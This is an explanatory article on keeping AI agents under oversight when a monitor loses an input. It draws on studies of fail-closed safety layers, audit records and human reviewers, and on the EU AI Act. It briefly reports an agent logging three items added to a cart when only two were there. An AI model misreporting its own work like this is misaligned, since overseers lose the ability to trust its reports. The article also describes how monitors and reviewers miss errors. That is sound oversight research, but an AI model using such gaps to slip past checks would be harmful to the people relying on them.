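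The 38.7% results mostly from how the researchers set up the simulation. They gave the layer a 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of noticing a violation, depending on the environment. The average was 60%, close to the measured detection rate of 61.3%. In a separate test at maximum sensitivity, the layer detected 96.4% of violations and no unsafe actions continued. Qin and colleagues expect higher sensitivity to cause more false alarms, but the published results for this test include no false alarm rate, so it's unclear whether the benefits would justify the extra stops.

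The study still illustrates a basic limit of failing closed. The rule applies only when the system detects that its monitor has failed, so it doesn't protect against violations that a working monitor misses. A fail-closed payments office would hold a payment if the screenshot were missing, but would release it if the screenshot were frozen and looked normal.

Rolling back the robot's actions was also unreliable. It succeeded in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some actions could not be reversed. For robots, a slower or more limited action, like the driving guard's corrected commands in the last section, may be a better fallback than stopping completely or trying to undo an action.

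### When the missing input is a record

Besides evidence about whether a payment is correct, an agent may lack the records it needs to explain the payment or recover from a failure. In ordinary software, a missing log line is an observability gap, meaning engineers can't see what happened. Erman and colleagues argue that for an agent it can be an *assurance gap*, meaning the system lacks the records to justify its actions, recover from them or complete them safely.

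Suppose the agent clicks "Pay" and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The payment may or may not have gone through. If the agent tries again, it could pay twice, and if it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing. Erman and colleagues recommend an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries so that the receiver can recognise a duplicate. The agent can then safely resend the same request, as long as it saved the key before the first attempt.

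This design marks a commit point, the boundary between planning and an action with outside consequences. At this point, the system must record who or what authorised the action, what its effect was and how to compensate for it if necessary. It also records which version of the policy applied and how old the observations behind the decision were. A low-risk service can record much less.

The monitor could therefore check the records as well as the payment. If the approval is missing from the log, the payment isn't ready to go out, even if the amount and account are correct. This is stricter than checking whether the payment is probably fine, and it ensures that the company can later prove someone approved a disputed payment.

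Erman and colleagues present an architecture and a plan for validating it, but no experimental results. They also exclude deliberate attacks and forged evidence. The design could help after a crash or a dropped connection, but a complete record doesn't protect the company if a fraudster wrote part of it.

### How often reviewers catch hidden errors

The cost comparison assumed that asking a person always prevents the harm. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well people check an agent's work. In the study, 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden defect.

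Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a payment is safe.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants ran at least one check beyond the required test, but only 35 cases included a check that could have revealed the defect. In one task, the program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example couldn't reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have. A payment reviewer can make the same mistake by carefully rereading a clear screenshot when the missing evidence is a phone call.

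Suppose a reviewer catches a share q of wrong payments. The expected cost of asking is then

A + (1 − q) · p · H.

If the reviewer catches 39% of wrong payments (q = 39%), the risk is 9.2% and the harm is €2,000, asking costs about €161, compared with €150 for stopping. Asking is cheaper only if the reviewer catches at least 46% of wrong payments. The 39% comes from programming tasks, where the rate ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so it isn't an estimate for payments. A reviewer who can phone the supplier probably has a much easier job than one looking for an unknown bug, but an operator should measure q before relying on human review.

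Warnings helped, at least briefly. When the supplied tests failed and a comment pointed to the problem, participants readily noticed it. If the next task contained a hidden defect, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. If a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The evidence that alertness fades so quickly is weak, however, because the second group had only six participants and, overall, people did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. Attaching a warning to every affected payment, instead of announcing an outage once in the morning, would still be sensible.

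*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in three studies of screen-operating agents, with 12 participants each. In one case, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer interface could therefore increase reviewers' trust in the agent without making them more accurate, although the study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy.

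*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies didn't improve people's success in correcting problematic actions as much once they were visible. This suggests that the payments office should put the phone confirmation into the agent's plan from the start rather than rely on a reviewer to notice at the end that it is missing.

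Frequent requests can also lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These figures can't show how often human review fails, because they include only cases where something went wrong.

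### What to tell the reviewer about a lost channel

A request such as "Low confidence. Approve payment?" gives the reviewer almost nothing to work with. It doesn't reveal that the recording is missing, so the reviewer will probably look at the inputs that remain and find that they match. As *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues, a person in the loop has no meaningful control if the evidence is wrong or arrives too late. A better message for the payment to the paper supplier would be:

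> The amount on the screen matches the approved order (€4,800), but there is no confirmation that the supplier approved the new bank account. The call recording is missing, and two attempts to retrieve it failed. To settle this, someone needs to call the supplier on the number already on file, not the number on the invoice. If nobody replies by 16:00, the payment stays on hold.

The message gives the unanswered question before the reassuring evidence, and includes the check that could answer it. It also distinguishes "not confirmed" from "contradicted". If the supplier had denied the new account on the phone, the reviewer would need to treat the case as possible fraud rather than a technical fault.

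The harness should label old or reconstructed evidence for the reviewer, as it does for the monitor. It should also note in the message if several payments have lost the same input, because a reviewer who receives them one at a time may not recognise an attack or a wider outage.

Giving reviewers more detail doesn't always help them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that supervising an agent through a split screen, with its plan beside its actions, narrowed people's attention and increased their mental load. Reviewers should have access to the full record, but they shouldn't have to read it to find out what is missing.

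An operator can test the message before using it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) offers a suitable design, in which 80 participants made 960 approval decisions using one of four screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts and differed only in how they were organised. For lost channels, the operator could show two groups the same payments, include the line that names the missing input for only one group, and count how many wrong payments each group approves. The test should also include correct payments, to measure false alarms.

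### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains rules on logging, human oversight and robustness for the AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles are especially relevant to a monitor that loses an input:

- *Article 12* requires the system to record events automatically. Under Article 19, the provider has to keep these logs for at least six months.
- *Article 14* requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding it, intervening and overriding its output. The text adopted in 2024 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.
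- *Article 15* requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve it.

None of these articles specifies whether to fail open or fail closed when a particular input disappears. But the term "safe state" suggests that cutting the power isn't enough if an abrupt stop would be dangerous. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding compliance problems, treats a lack of redundancy, fail-safes, rollback or graceful degradation as a robustness gap.

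Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a basic log can show that an action took place, but not whether a person had the authority and time to prevent it. To show this for the payment, the harness would need to record when it asked the reviewer, which inputs were missing then, what the reviewer was allowed to do and when the payment would become irreversible. Janssen doesn't claim that Article 12 requires all of this, and has published a plan for testing the idea but no results yet.

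The invoice agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, not routine payments to suppliers. An agent that screens job applicants would be more likely to count as high-risk. Qin and colleagues place robots in the first category of Annex III, but that category covers biometrics, and many robots count as machinery. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to a recent amendment, machinery no longer falls under the Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machinery.

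The high-risk rules don't apply yet. Those for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new date is 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The rules for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I start on 2 August 2028.
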